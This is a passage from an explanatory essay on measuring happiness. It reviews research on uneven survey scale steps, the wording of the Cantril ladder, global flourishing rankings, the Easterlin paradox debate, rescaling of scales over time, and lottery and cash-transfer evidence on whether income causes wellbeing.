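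Kaiser and Lepinteur put the average cost at 0.17, after excluding people who failed the checks and correcting for those who barely moved the sliders. About 36% of people said they had wanted equal spacing, roughly another third had costs below 0.2, and very few had costs above 0.5. For comparison, random slider positions give an average cost of about 0.3.

Other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which showed how much actual height each step covered. This gave a cost of 0.14. The same exercise with weight gave higher figures, 0.17 and 0.24 in two surveys. In another method, the researchers told a random half of the participants to treat the steps as equal, and comparing their answers with everyone else's gave 0.12. Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that people depart only mildly from equal steps, and they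 consider values up to about 0.20 plausible.

However, mild departures from equal spacing can still leave some steps much larger than others. On a 0–10 scale, a cost of 0.2 is compatible with five steps worth 1.6 units each and five worth 0.4. If the larger steps are all at the bottom, moving from 0 to 5 is worth four times as much as moving from 5 to 10. But individual departures follow no common pattern. If one person's widest gap is between 3 and 4 and another's is between 8 and 9, they partly cancel in an average. Bending everyone's scale in the same way, at a cost of 0.2, is therefore probably a harsh test.

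### Testing 73 papers

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied that test to the published research. They searched 30 leading economics journals for studies of individual wellbeing from January 2010 to May 2025, found 97 that qualified, and reproduced the 73 whose data they could get. These contained 28,522 coefficients, each an estimate of how wellbeing varies with something such as income, age or a policy. For each coefficient, they calculated the smallest departure from equal steps that would reverse its sign.

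Plausible transformations can reverse about 25% of the coefficients. If any transformation is allowed, however extreme, the share rises to about 60%, so Bond and Lang were right that the problem is widespread in principle.

About 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed, and many of the estimates were uncertain to begin with, so the 25% does not mean that a quarter of the published findings are unsafe. Plausible transformations reversed almost none of the results that the papers discussed and that were significant at the 5% level. Estimates from natural experiments, where an outside event changes people's circumstances, were also harder to reverse. But about 85% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance under a plausible transformation, even though their signs stayed the same.

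Results based on wellbeing scales are also less often reversible than results based on other scales that economists use without much worry. In the five leading economics journals, some transformation of the scale can reverse the sign of 41% of wellbeing coefficients, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust. An economist who rejects happiness surveys because the steps on their scales are uneven should also reject surveys of risk attitudes and trust.

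These calculations change the spacing of the scale in the same way for everyone. They don't show whether a Finn's 7 means the same as an American's, or whether people's use of the numbers shifts over the decades. Such a shift is the kind of rescaling that matters for long-run trends.

### Exchange rates

Higher income goes with better lives, and unemployment with worse ones, however people space the steps on Gallup's ladder question. In a regression on 1,233,716 answers to that question in the United States, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that no transformation of the scale could reverse the sign of either income or unemployment. This is reassuring for a government deciding whether income is good for people at all.

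A government that wants to maximise wellbeing needs to know more than that. It has a limited budget, so it has to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. It needs an *exchange rate*, such as how much extra income makes up for being unemployed. With equal steps, the American data give unemployment a coefficient of −0.662 and log income (in natural logarithms) a coefficient of 0.402. Dividing the first by the second, and ignoring the minus sign, gives 1.647. An unemployed person would then need extra income of

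$$e^{1.647}-1 \approx 4.19$$

times their present income to be as satisfied as before. At the sample's median of $54,000, that is about $226,000 a year. Plausible transformations move the figure anywhere between $186,000 and $312,000. Both signs are as secure as they could be, and the price still varies by more than $100,000.

The exchange rate is less stable than the signs because the two effects can occur at different parts of the scale. Suppose unemployment mostly moves people from 5 to 3, while extra income mostly moves people from 7 to 8. If the lower steps are larger than the upper ones, unemployment is worse relative to low income than it appears from the raw numbers. The exchange rate would stay fixed only if the two effects were in the same proportion at every step.

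In the nine studies that included both unemployment and household income, the average ratio ranges from about 2 to 5 under plausible transformations, and from 1 to 10 if any transformation is allowed. Suppose a jobs programme would lower everyone's income by 1%, or 0.010 units of log income, and cut the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the coefficients are causal, the lower unemployment is worth 0.006 units per person at a ratio of 2 (0.003 × 2) and 0.015 at a ratio of 5, so the programme does harm at the lower ratio and good at the higher one. Two ministries that use the same survey and agree that income is good and unemployment is bad could therefore reach opposite decisions because they chose different transformations.

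This matters more the harder someone optimises. A cautious government that ran one such programme with the wrong rate would do little harm. An optimiser keeps making the same trade for as long as it appears to raise wellbeing, so with the wrong rate it will go on giving up income for jobs, or jobs for income, after wellbeing has started to fall. One defence is to make only the trades that raise wellbeing at both ends of the plausible range of rates. In this example, a programme with the same cost would qualify if it cut unemployment by more than about half a percentage point.

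The relative value of a dollar to rich and poor people is also an exchange rate. As Kaiser and Lepinteur recount, the economist Andrew Oswald warned in 2008 that if reported scores don't rise in proportion to wellbeing, this could distort the estimated curve between income and wellbeing. If people need a much larger improvement to go from 8 to 9 than from 5 to 6, their scores will level off at high incomes faster than their wellbeing does. The estimate that a dollar does nearly three times as much for someone on $50,000 as for someone on $200,000 therefore holds only if the steps on the phone scale were about equal. Uneven steps probably couldn't erase the whole difference, but they could easily change its size.

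### What the ladder brings to mind

A scale with perfectly even steps may still measure something other than what its user wants. Much of the evidence on national income comes from the Cantril ladder. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of its wording by randomly assigning 1,581 British adults to one of five versions of the question. One group got the original, a second got it without the image of the ladder, and a third got it without the image or the words "bottom" and "top". The fourth group rated their lives by happiness instead, and the fifth by harmony. Afterwards participants described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them.

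In the original version, 17.3% of the words people used concerned power or money. Removing the ladder cut this by 6 percentage points, and removing "bottom" and "top" as well cut it by 10.3. People who had not seen a ladder still mentioned money, but they wrote more about financial security and less about being rich. People asked the harmony question wrote more about family, friends and balance.

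The ratings also differed in how closely they were linked to people's sense of their own social status. The standardised coefficient was 0.54 for the original ladder, 0.43 without the ladder image and 0.31 for the happiness question. The status question also used a picture of a ladder, which may have somewhat inflated the figure for the original. Even so, the result suggests that part of the strong relation between income and ladder scores comes from how the question is asked. Nilsson and colleagues did not test how much of the gap between rich and poor countries this explains, and most of the words people wrote about the original ladder concerned neither power nor money.

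Participants also said where on the scale they would like to be. Fewer than a third of those given the original ladder question chose 10, although it defines 10 as the best possible life for the person answering. Their average choice was 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder image. Perhaps people take the top to mean a life of great wealth and status, and don't want that much of either. If so, a government that maximised ladder scores would be aiming for a higher position on the ladder than its citizens want.

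### Flourishing in rich and poor countries

Broader measures change the picture of national income more than rewording the ladder does. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. Their index averages twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The financial questions ask how often people worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing. Since researchers disagree about whether money is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it, VanderWeele and colleagues calculated the index both ways. Some of the results, with each country's rank in brackets:

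| Country | Without financial questions | With financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 7.02 (15th) |
| Tanzania | 7.48 (11th) | 7.19 (9th) |
| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

The flourishing index and the ladder differ most clearly at the extremes of income. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing*, which uses the same survey, puts GDP per person at $80,412 in the United States and $1,326 in Tanzania, almost six doublings apart. At 0.7 ladder points per doubling, the United States should lead by about 4 points. On the flourishing index, Tanzania is 0.3 points ahead when the financial questions are excluded, and the two countries are about level when they are included.

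Poverty doesn't explain the ranking either. Turkey comes second to last, while Israel and Poland are in the top five on the full index. With only 22 countries, a few unusual ones can shape the whole pattern, and the scores depend on how people in each country use the numbers. People in some countries may also be more willing to agree that they always act to promote good, which is one of the character questions. The ladder and the broader measures are also related. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, reports that national averages on the ladder and on a flourishing index rise together, though their patterns differ by region, by age and over time.

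Whether Brazil or Sweden ranks higher depends on the weights inside such an index. Brazil leads by 0.59 points without the financial questions and trails by 0.08 with them. The published averages imply financial security scores of about 4.0 in Brazil and 7.4 in Sweden. The two countries would tie if finances made up about 15% of the index. VanderWeele and colleagues weight each of the six areas equally, at just under 17%, so Sweden comes out ahead. Equal weighting treats one point of financial security as worth exactly one point of health or friendship. That seems a fair default, but nobody derived it from evidence about what makes lives go well.

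The amount of income that matches a job's effect on wellbeing also differs between countries. In the United States, people in work score 1.50 points higher on the full index than unemployed people. In Kenya the gap is 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. These are only correlations, and unemployment may mean something quite different where many people work for themselves. But an optimiser that applied the American estimate in Kenya would give up a lot of income for jobs that, on this evidence, might make little difference to how well people there say they are living.

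## What happened to happiness as countries grew richer

Tracking happiness within countries over time gives more direct evidence about growth than comparing rich countries with poor ones. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin did this for the United States, the only country with a long enough record. Happiness there had risen for some years and then fallen back, with little net change, although incomes had grown. Yet in any single survey, richer Americans were happier than poorer ones.

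The Easterlin paradox has changed meaning as researchers have collected more data. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *The Easterlin Paradox* that Easterlin added more countries in 1995 and poorer ones in 2010. In 2010, he and his colleagues also clarified that they meant long-run trends, not year-to-year changes. In its modern form, the paradox is that richer people and countries are happier at any one time, but over the long run, countries whose incomes grow faster don't become happier any faster, or not by an amount distinguishable from zero.

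Happiness has risen in most of the countries with long records. The paradox is only that it has risen about as much in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones, though people often take it to mean that happiness never changes. No single country can therefore refute it. If income and happiness both rose in Denmark, growth may have caused the gain in happiness, but so may a new pension scheme.

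### Comparing long-run trends

In 2022, Easterlin and O’Connor, in *The Easterlin Paradox*, published a test covering up to 123 countries. They first fit a straight line through each country's happiness scores over the years. Its slope is the country's average gain or loss in points per year. They then calculate how fast GDP per person grew on average, after inflation, between the country's first and last happiness surveys. Finally, they compare the countries with one another by fitting a second line:

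$$\Delta H_c = \alpha + \beta\, g_c$$

Here $\Delta H_c$ is the yearly change in happiness in country $c$, and $g_c$ is its growth rate in per cent. The slope $\beta$ is the extra points of happiness per year associated with each extra percentage point of growth. The paradox predicts that $\beta$ is close to zero. The constant $\alpha$ is the expected yearly change in happiness when growth is zero, and it can be positive.

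Long records are essential because happiness rises and falls with the business cycle. Suppose a country's happiness swings between 6.8 in recessions and 7.2 in booms, with no lasting gain. A survey that starts at the bottom of a recession and ends at the next peak eight years later would show happiness rising by 0.05 points a year. If income grew by 3% a year over the same period, researchers would conclude that each doubling of income adds more than a point, when the long-run gain is zero.

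Ward, De Keulenaer and colleagues (2014) estimate that economic losses reduce happiness more than twice as much as equal gains raise it. A government might therefore do more good by preventing a slump than by adding the same amount to a boom.

The former communist countries are the hardest cases. Their economies shrank severely during the transition to capitalism, and many people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare. In 13 of these countries, including Slovenia, the life satisfaction surveys began only near or after the lowest point, so they cover the recovery but not the collapse. Easterlin and O'Connor leave these countries out of their main test. Excluding them is reasonable but makes a large difference, because they had the fastest growth and the largest gains in happiness.

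### Results for up to 123 countries

The longest records come from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which between them have suitable data for 67 countries. The averages for each group, over periods between 1981 and 2019, are:

| Country group | Number of countries | Growth in GDP per person (% a year) | Change in life satisfaction (points a year, 1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
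| Developed | 23 | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| Less developed | 21 | 4.2 | 0.024 |
| Transition, surveys cover the collapse | 10 | 2.9 | 0.036 |
| Transition, surveys cover only the recovery | 13 | 5.1 | 0.092 |

The less developed countries grew faster than the developed ones and gained more happiness, but within each group, the faster-growing countries gained no more than the slower ones. Easterlin and O'Connor left out the 13 recovery-only countries and estimated the slope $\beta$ at 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002. They repeated the test with Gallup's ladder question, which covers 123 countries but for only 12 to 15 years. When they removed all 27 transition countries, the slope was 0.002, with a standard error of 0.003. Neither slope differs significantly from zero.

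At a slope of 0.001, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point. The Gallup slope implies 500 years, and the largest slope in any of their analyses, 0.01, implies 100 years. O'Connor was still using this last figure in 2026 to argue that growth doesn't make a meaningful difference.

He also rejects the popular compromise that growth makes poor countries happier but stops working once they are rich. That idea comes mostly from comparing countries at a single point in time. In the Gallup data, the slope relating happiness to income over time was smaller in the 71 less developed countries than in the developed ones, and not significant in either group. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew strongly while happiness stagnated. Happiness and income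 rose together in South Africa and Russia, but South Africa was also ending apartheid and Russia was recovering from the collapse of communism.

### Economists and sociologists who disagree

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) made the best-known case against the Easterlin paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*. They found a clear link between average happiness and GDP per person across countries, with no income level at which the link ended, and found that happiness rose as countries' economies grew. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers later reported that satisfaction rose faster in countries whose economies grew faster, which directly contradicts Easterlin.

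Sacks and Stevenson compared how steeply wellbeing rises with income across individuals and across countries. If people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, richer people within a country would be happier than poorer ones, but raising everyone's income would make no difference. They found roughly the same slope in both comparisons and concluded that absolute income must matter. A further draft, Sacks (2013), found that wellbeing and GDP grow together over both short and long periods, and that the world's gain in happiness was about what would be expected from its economic growth.

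The result for Japan depends heavily on how researchers handle the data. Easterlin and O'Connor cite it as a country where incomes soared between 1958 and 1987 while happiness stayed flat. But the Japanese survey changed its questions over the years. Stevenson and Wolfers gave each version of the question its own baseline, held unemployment constant, and extended the period to 2007. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, they found a significant slope of 0.24 per unit of log GDP, or about 0.17 (in the study's units) for each doubling of GDP. Holding unemployment constant probably removes some of the effect of booms and slumps, but it doesn't rule out other causes that changed over the same decades.

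Easterlin and O'Connor reply that these critics mistake recoveries for trends. They say that Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers left out an available wave of the World Values Survey, which would have added five to seven years, and cut European series, some of them 30 years or longer, into ten-year pieces. This is a fair objection to the claim about the long run, though it also applies, more weakly, to Easterlin and O'Connor's own Gallup series, which can be as short as 12 years.

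The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has argued with Easterlin for decades. He and his colleagues find that happiness has often risen within countries as their economies have grown, so growth is compatible with rising happiness. O'Connor objects that almost every country grows over the long run, so a rise in happiness will usually coincide with growth whether or not growth caused it. Correlating yearly figures within one country again picks up the short-term effects of the business cycle.

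### Is the effect small?

In *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should maximise the long-run rate of sustainable growth, within limits set by human rights. His measure of wealth is broader than GDP and includes leisure and the environment. His argument relies on compounding. A country that grows by 3% a year instead of 2% will be about 2.7 times as rich after a century as it would otherwise have been, and about seven times as rich after two centuries. Anyone who gives full weight to future people should therefore care a great deal about one percentage point of growth.

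In *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022), Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute presents the Easterlin paradox as a challenge to the view that economic growth makes people happier. He concluded at the time that Easterlin had the stronger case and that growth alone could not be relied on to raise average wellbeing.

Later that year came Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, a reanalysis by an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. It points out that the slopes look tiny partly because of their units. An extra percentage point of growth takes 71 years to produce one extra doubling of income:

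$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.02}\right)^{71} \approx 2$$

Multiplying each slope by 71 therefore gives the gain in happiness per doubling, which is 0.07 points for one of the two main estimates and 0.17 for the other. For comparison, Founders Pledge uses the Happier Lives Institute's estimate that a cash transfer which doubles a poor person's income adds about 0.14 points per household member. Growth would then do about as much for happiness as cash transfers, which many donors consider a good use of funds.

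The same conversion shows that the 100-year figure isn't evidence of a paradox. A slope of 0.01 is about 0.7 points of happiness per doubling of income, the same as the difference between countries at one time. Even if a poor country moved up the line from Burundi to Norway as it grew, one extra percentage point of annual growth would take about a century to add one point of happiness. The figure does mean that a government shouldn't expect extra growth to raise happiness much before the next election.

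Founders Pledge also found that small changes to the test had large effects:

| Countries and years in the test | Points of happiness per doubling of income |
|---|---|
| World and European Values data, main test | 0.07 |
| Gallup data, main test | 0.17 |
| Gallup data, with India treated as a transition country and left out | 0.3 |
| Gallup data, with 2020 as the last year | 0.3 |
| Gallup data, with eight countries that have only 10 or 11 years of surveys | 0.4 |
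| Either survey, with transition countries included | 0.4 |

Founders Pledge puts the slope across countries at about 0.5, so the altered estimates are closer to that than to zero. The argument for counting India as a transition economy is that Easterlin and O'Connor already count China as one, and India also moved away from socialism gradually. The result for 2020 is less convincing. Besides changing the end year, Founders Pledge used different GDP data, included more countries and simplified the calculation of happiness trends. The year 2020 is also a poor end point for measuring long-run growth, because many economies shrank suddenly in the first year of the pandemic.

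In the online discussion of the Founders Pledge post, O'Connor replied that doubling someone's income over 71 years can't be compared with doubling it at once. He counted the extra income over those years as 32 years' worth of doubled income. Dividing the final gain of 0.142 points by 32 gives 0.004 points per year of doubled income. But he counted the extra income in every year and the extra happiness only in the last. Adding up the happiness as well gives about 5.1 points, each lasting a year, and dividing by 32 gives 0.16, very close to the original estimate. O'Connor accepted a similar calculation for the first 13.5 years, as long as it was expressed in points lasting one year. He still considered the gain too small to make growth a priority, and thought governments could find more effective policies.

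His other, stronger objection is that the relation between growth and happiness appears to weaken over longer periods, so people may get used to gains that a study of cash transfers would count in full. On this view, it is a coincidence that a cash transfer and a doubling of GDP give similar figures.

Plant changed his position after reading the reanalysis. He wrote in the same discussion that there probably isn't enough data to know whether the paradox is true, and credited the economist Caspar Kaiser with pointing out that the main slope is smaller than its standard error. The effect of adding or removing one country would then be mostly luck. Plant remained sceptical of prioritising growth, because even a real effect would be small and nobody knows how to reliably raise a country's growth rate.

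The published standard errors support Plant's first point. Converted to points per doubling, the 95% range is roughly −0.2 to 0.35 for the longer surveys and −0.25 to 0.6 for Gallup. Both ranges include zero and the slope across individuals worldwide, 0.3. Both exclude the slope between countries, 0.7, though Gallup's range includes Founders Pledge's lower figure of 0.5. A government that expects growth to deliver the whole difference in happiness between poor and rich countries is therefore probably expecting too much, but the data don't show whether it should expect about half of that or nothing.

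The same test also performs badly on other policies. When Founders Pledge replaced growth with improvements in health, the slope was either negative or about a tenth as large as the one for GDP. For pollution, the slope had the wrong sign, since countries where pollution took more years of healthy life had become happier. Founders Pledge put little confidence in these results. A comparison of national trends that can make pollution look beneficial can also miss a real benefit of growth.

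### Harder to satisfy, or stricter with the scale

Both sides have so far assumed that a 7 means the same thing from one decade to the next. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, ask what follows if it doesn't. Suppose a woman's home, health and holidays all improve over 20 years, but she answers 7 both times. She may feel no better because her expectations rose with her circumstances, which psychologists call the *hedonic treadmill*. Or she may feel better but grade more strictly because the best life she can imagine has improved too, which is called *rescaling*.

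Prati and Senik write the difference as follows, with $c$ for a person's circumstances, $a$ for their aspirations, $h$ for latent wellbeing and $f$ for the reporting function:

$$\text{treadmill: score} = f\big(h(c,\,a)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{rescaling: score} = f\big(h(c),\,a\big)$$

Under the treadmill explanation, higher aspirations reduce people's happiness, whereas under rescaling they lower only the score people give it. Either way, scores can stay flat while circumstances and aspirations rise together, so ordinary survey data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

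Prati and Senik also use people's memories. In 1959, Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on the ladder on average. In 1964, Gallup asked another sample where they had stood five years earlier, and the average was 5.92. If people remember their feelings well, the 1964 sample rated 1959 lower because they were using a stricter scale.

Some of the gap may be forgetting. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart. At the second interview, people rated their lives of two weeks earlier 0.12 points lower than they had at the time. Few people's scales could have changed so quickly, so Prati and Senik treat this difference as memory error. Adding 0.12 to the recalled score gives 6.04. If the scale has stretched, each step in 1964 was 6.58 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 1.09 times as large as a step in 1959. The average 1964 score of 6.81 would then be 7.42 on the 1959 scale.

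They repeat this for ten five-year periods and multiply the results together. With $S$ for the average score in a period and $R$ for people's recollection of the period before, latent wellbeing on the 1959 scale is:

$$h_t = S_t \times \prod_{n=1}^{t} \frac{S_{n-1}}{R_n + 0.12}$$

In a second version, the whole scale moves up without stretching, so they add the differences instead of multiplying the ratios.

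The raw American average rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 7.28 in 2008, but the increases coincide with changes of survey, and no single survey shows a clear trend. The corrected series reaches 17.2 in the last period, about two and a half times its starting value, on a scale that originally ended at 10. If the scale only moved up, latent wellbeing roughly doubled. GDP per person almost tripled over the same years, so on this reading there is no puzzle of stagnant American happiness.

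The result depends heavily on the memory correction. On average across the nine steps from one period to the next, people's recollections fall about 0.8 points below the original scores. If people generally underrate their lives of five years ago by that much, for reasons unrelated to the scale, the corrected series is as flat as the raw one. Prati and Senik assume the memory error is the same over five years as over two weeks. To support this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and found the same average error for both.

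But Easterlin had suggested a kind of error that this experiment can't detect. When people recall how satisfied they were, they may think of what they owned at the time and judge it by today's aspirations. Someone who remembers a cramped flat with no washing machine may conclude that they were less happy there, although they didn't mind it then. People's possessions and aspirations don't change much in two weeks, so this error would hardly show in the experiment, but it could be large over five years of growth. The treadmill can therefore explain the gap in people's recollections just as well as rescaling can.

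Other evidence suggests that at least some rescaling occurs. When Prati and Senik asked Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower. The correction also gives plausible results in bad times. Ukrainians' average ladder score was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the corrected score fell by about two points. In a British panel, corrected changes correlated more strongly than raw ones with people's own statements about whether their lives had got better or worse (0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.34). The British test is weaker than it looks because the correction amounts to subtracting a person's remembered score from their present one, and people gave both scores in the same interview as the statement.

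Prati and Senik don't claim to have refuted the treadmill. They expect the truth to lie between the raw series, which assumes no rescaling, and the corrected one, which assumes no adaptation, because they consider both assumptions implausibly extreme. Their long series covers only one country, whereas the modern paradox concerns differences between countries. For rescaling to explain that paradox, people in fast-growing countries would need to have raised their standards for a given satisfaction score faster than people elsewhere. That seems plausible, but showing it would require decades of data on remembered satisfaction from many countries.

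If people are on a treadmill, a government that maximises income will put in a lot of effort for very little gain in wellbeing. If they are instead rescaling their answers, a government that judges growth by happiness scores may give up a policy that works. It could even raise the scores by making people expect less from life. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by raw scores, despite the lockdown. Prati and Senik estimate that latent wellbeing fell that year, while the scale shrank because the best life people could hope for had become worse.

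### Why rich countries could be happier without growth causing it

Easterlin's main explanation for flat happiness trends is social comparison. People judge their income against the incomes around them, so when everyone's income rises, the standard rises too. This can also explain why rich people are happier than their poorer neighbours. Founders Pledge points out that it doesn't easily explain why rich countries are happier than poor ones, because most people in Burundi compare themselves with other Burundians.

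Easterlin's answer is the *head-start hypothesis*. As O'Connor describes it, north-western Europe had strong institutions and good education, and its countries were the first to sustain economic growth. The idea that governments are responsible for people's happiness also arose there. More than a century after the industrial revolution began, these countries were the first to introduce policies for stable employment, worker protection and a social safety net. Income and happiness then spread in a similar geographical pattern, and today the same countries rank high on both. Easterlin gives a similar account of life expectancy, which he attributes to the spread of medical and sanitary knowledge.

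On this account, a poor country could copy the policies without waiting to become rich. Some national histories fit this account. In China during the 1990s, GDP per person rose dramatically, but jobs disappeared, the safety net broke down, and happiness fell. Happiness recovered after the government addressed both problems. In Japan, happiness was fairly stable during the boom of the 1980s and began to improve in the following two decades, when growth was slower but the safety net expanded. Easterlin and O'Connor also found that in ten European countries, the generosity of the safety net was the best predictor of long-run changes in life satisfaction.

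Safety nets cost money, though, and governments of rich countries have more to spend. If growth pays for pensions and unemployment benefits, and these make people happier, then growth is one of the causes, even if a government can waste the money. Easterlin and O'Connor maintain that such policies work at fairly low levels of GDP. A country could presumably afford some protection at that stage and much more as it grew richer. Founders Pledge adds that if Ethiopia became as rich as the United States but stayed as unhappy as a typical poor country, it would be unlike any country in the data. The head-start hypothesis allows for this outcome, but defenders of growth can reasonably ask why nobody has observed it.

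Researchers have more recently studied when growth goes with rising happiness. O'Connor cites a study of 46 countries between 1981 and 2012, in which Małgorzata Mikucka and her colleagues found that happiness was more likely to rise with growth where income inequality was stable or falling and where people's trust in one another and their social ties did not decline. Shigehiro Oishi and Selin Kesebir similarly found that growth did not improve happiness when inequality rose. These findings could explain why the average slope is so close to zero, since countries where growth helped would offset countries where it didn't. But they are correlations, and competent government, for example, could produce growth, trust and happiness together.

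Stefano Bartolini, Francesco Sarracino and their colleagues suspect that growth itself can make the conditions fail. In their theory of *defensive growth*, people spend money to protect themselves from damage that growth has done. If a city builds over its parks and its residents no longer feel safe on the streets, they may buy gym memberships, security systems and larger private gardens. To pay for these, they work longer hours and see less of their friends. All of this raises GDP, although the residents are only trying to replace what they used to have for free. O'Connor reports some support for the theory, finding that growth has reduced trust in countries with high inequality, and that inequality, distrust and pollution are all associated with higher consumption. If the theory is right, a government that puts growth above everything else may reduce the trust and equality that allowed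 growth to make people happier in the past.

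## Whether more income causes more happiness, and at whose expense

National trends and comparisons of richer people with poorer ones do not establish whether income causes happiness. Good health, for example, helps people earn more and also makes them happier. Such a common cause, called a *confounder*, can make income and happiness rise together even if money has no effect on happiness.

A made-up town shows how much a confounder can inflate a difference. Half the residents earn twice as much as the other half. On a 0–10 happiness scale, being healthy adds 2 points and having the higher income adds 0.2.

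| | Happiness if healthy | Happiness if ill | Share who are healthy | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners | 7.5 | 5.5 | 70% | 6.9 |
| High earners | 7.7 | 5.7 | 90% | 7.5 |

A survey of the town would find high earners 0.6 points happier. But if the council doubled the low earners' incomes, their average would rise only from 6.9 to 7.1, because the money wouldn't cure the 30% who are ill. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that keeps the two quantities apart, with $H$ for happiness and $Y$ for income:

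$$E[H \mid Y=\text{high}] - E[H \mid Y=\text{low}] = 0.6$$

$$E[H \mid do(Y=\text{high})] - E[H \mid do(Y=\text{low})] = 0.2$$

The first line compares people who happen to have different incomes. The second, with *do*, compares what would happen if someone set a person's income at each level, regardless of their health. We can estimate the first from a survey, but we need the second to predict what a policy would do.

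*Reverse causation*, in which happier people go on to earn more, creates the same gap between the two numbers.

Researchers can try to remove confounding by comparing healthy people only with other healthy people. That would work in the made-up town, but real surveys never record every confounder. Researchers can also correct too much: if a higher income pays for a better doctor, holding health constant removes part of the money's effect. Confounding can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. Someone who works 60 hours a week earns more but sees less of their children, so the correlation may understate what the money alone does for them. The cleanest solution is to assign the money at random.

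### Swedish lottery winners

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Players differ from other people, and those who buy more tickets win more often, so comparing winners with the general public would be misleading. The researchers instead compared players within groups where only luck determined how much each person won. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and birth year who had held the same number of tickets that month but had not won a large prize. In the other two, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes in the same year under the same rules.

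About 3,360 players, 69% of those surveyed, answered, and together they had won $277 million after tax. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries. For each $100,000 won, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on the 0–10 scale. Happiness was 0.016 standard deviations higher and mental health 0.013, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The mental health questionnaire asked how often people had experienced good and bad feelings in the past two weeks, so it comes closer than the life satisfaction question to measuring experienced wellbeing.

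The gain in life satisfaction didn't fade, and was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000 among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. In earlier work on the same lotteries, the researchers had found that winners spend their prizes slowly and cut their working hours only a little. Most of the gain seems to come from winners' satisfaction with their finances, since holding that constant reduces the effect by 73%.

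The gain is still small for such a large sum. In a rough comparison with German data, Lindqvist and colleagues equate the gain from $100,000 with the gain from cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute.

Smaller lottery studies had given very different answers. The best known, from 1978, compared 22 winners of the Illinois lottery with 22 other people from the same areas and found no significant difference in happiness, which people often cite as evidence that winners soon get used to their money. Lindqvist and colleagues converted its result to their own units and got 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as their own figure for happiness. A study with only 22 winners was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

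A British study of 137 lottery winners, mostly of modest prizes, implied a gain in mental health of 2.95 standard deviations per $100,000, enough to lift an average person above 99.8% of the population. A small study can reach statistical significance only if chance inflates its estimate. For another earlier study, Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that a significant estimate would be 6.7 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 16% of the time.

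Lottery prizes are also an unusual kind of income. A salary comes with a job, which may bring friends and status, or back pain and less free time. Setting someone's income could therefore mean many different actions, and lottery studies measure the effect of only one. Lindqvist and colleagues suggest that their estimates are most relevant to large unconditional payments such as a basic income.

### Cash transfers in poorer countries

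Governments and charities have given money to poor households in many countries and compared them with similar households that received none. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, combined 45 studies from low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, recipients' subjective wellbeing was 0.13 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18), and their mental health was 0.07 higher. A gain of 0.13 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Larger transfers had larger effects, whether size was measured in money or relative to the recipient's previous income.

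That average depends on which studies reached the reviewers. Researchers may not submit disappointing results, and journals may reject them, which would make the published average too high. One warning sign of this *publication bias* is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. McGuire and colleagues ran the checks that were standard at the time and found no serious problem. In a comment the same year, František Bartoš and colleagues applied a newer correction and argued that the apparent gain in happiness might be an artefact of this bias. The two teams disagree about whether the newer method is reliable.

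Other evidence makes a true effect of zero hard to believe. Large randomised trials of lump sums from the charity GiveDirectly in East Africa found gains in subjective wellbeing of 0.07 to 0.24 standard deviations, and researchers are less likely to shelve large trials. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, pooled 115 studies of 72 randomised programmes, including unpublished working papers, and also found that psychological wellbeing improved. They acknowledge that a wide search reduces publication bias without removing it. The effect is probably positive, but the true average may well be below 0.13.

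The reviews also disagree about how long the benefit lasts. McGuire and colleagues found that it faded little. *Do cash transfers alleviate common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries?* (Wollburg, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 trials with 26,794 participants and found that the effect on depression shrank substantially over time. Few studies follow people for more than four years, so none of the reviews provides much evidence about a lifetime on a higher income.

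### Guaranteed incomes in the United States and Germany

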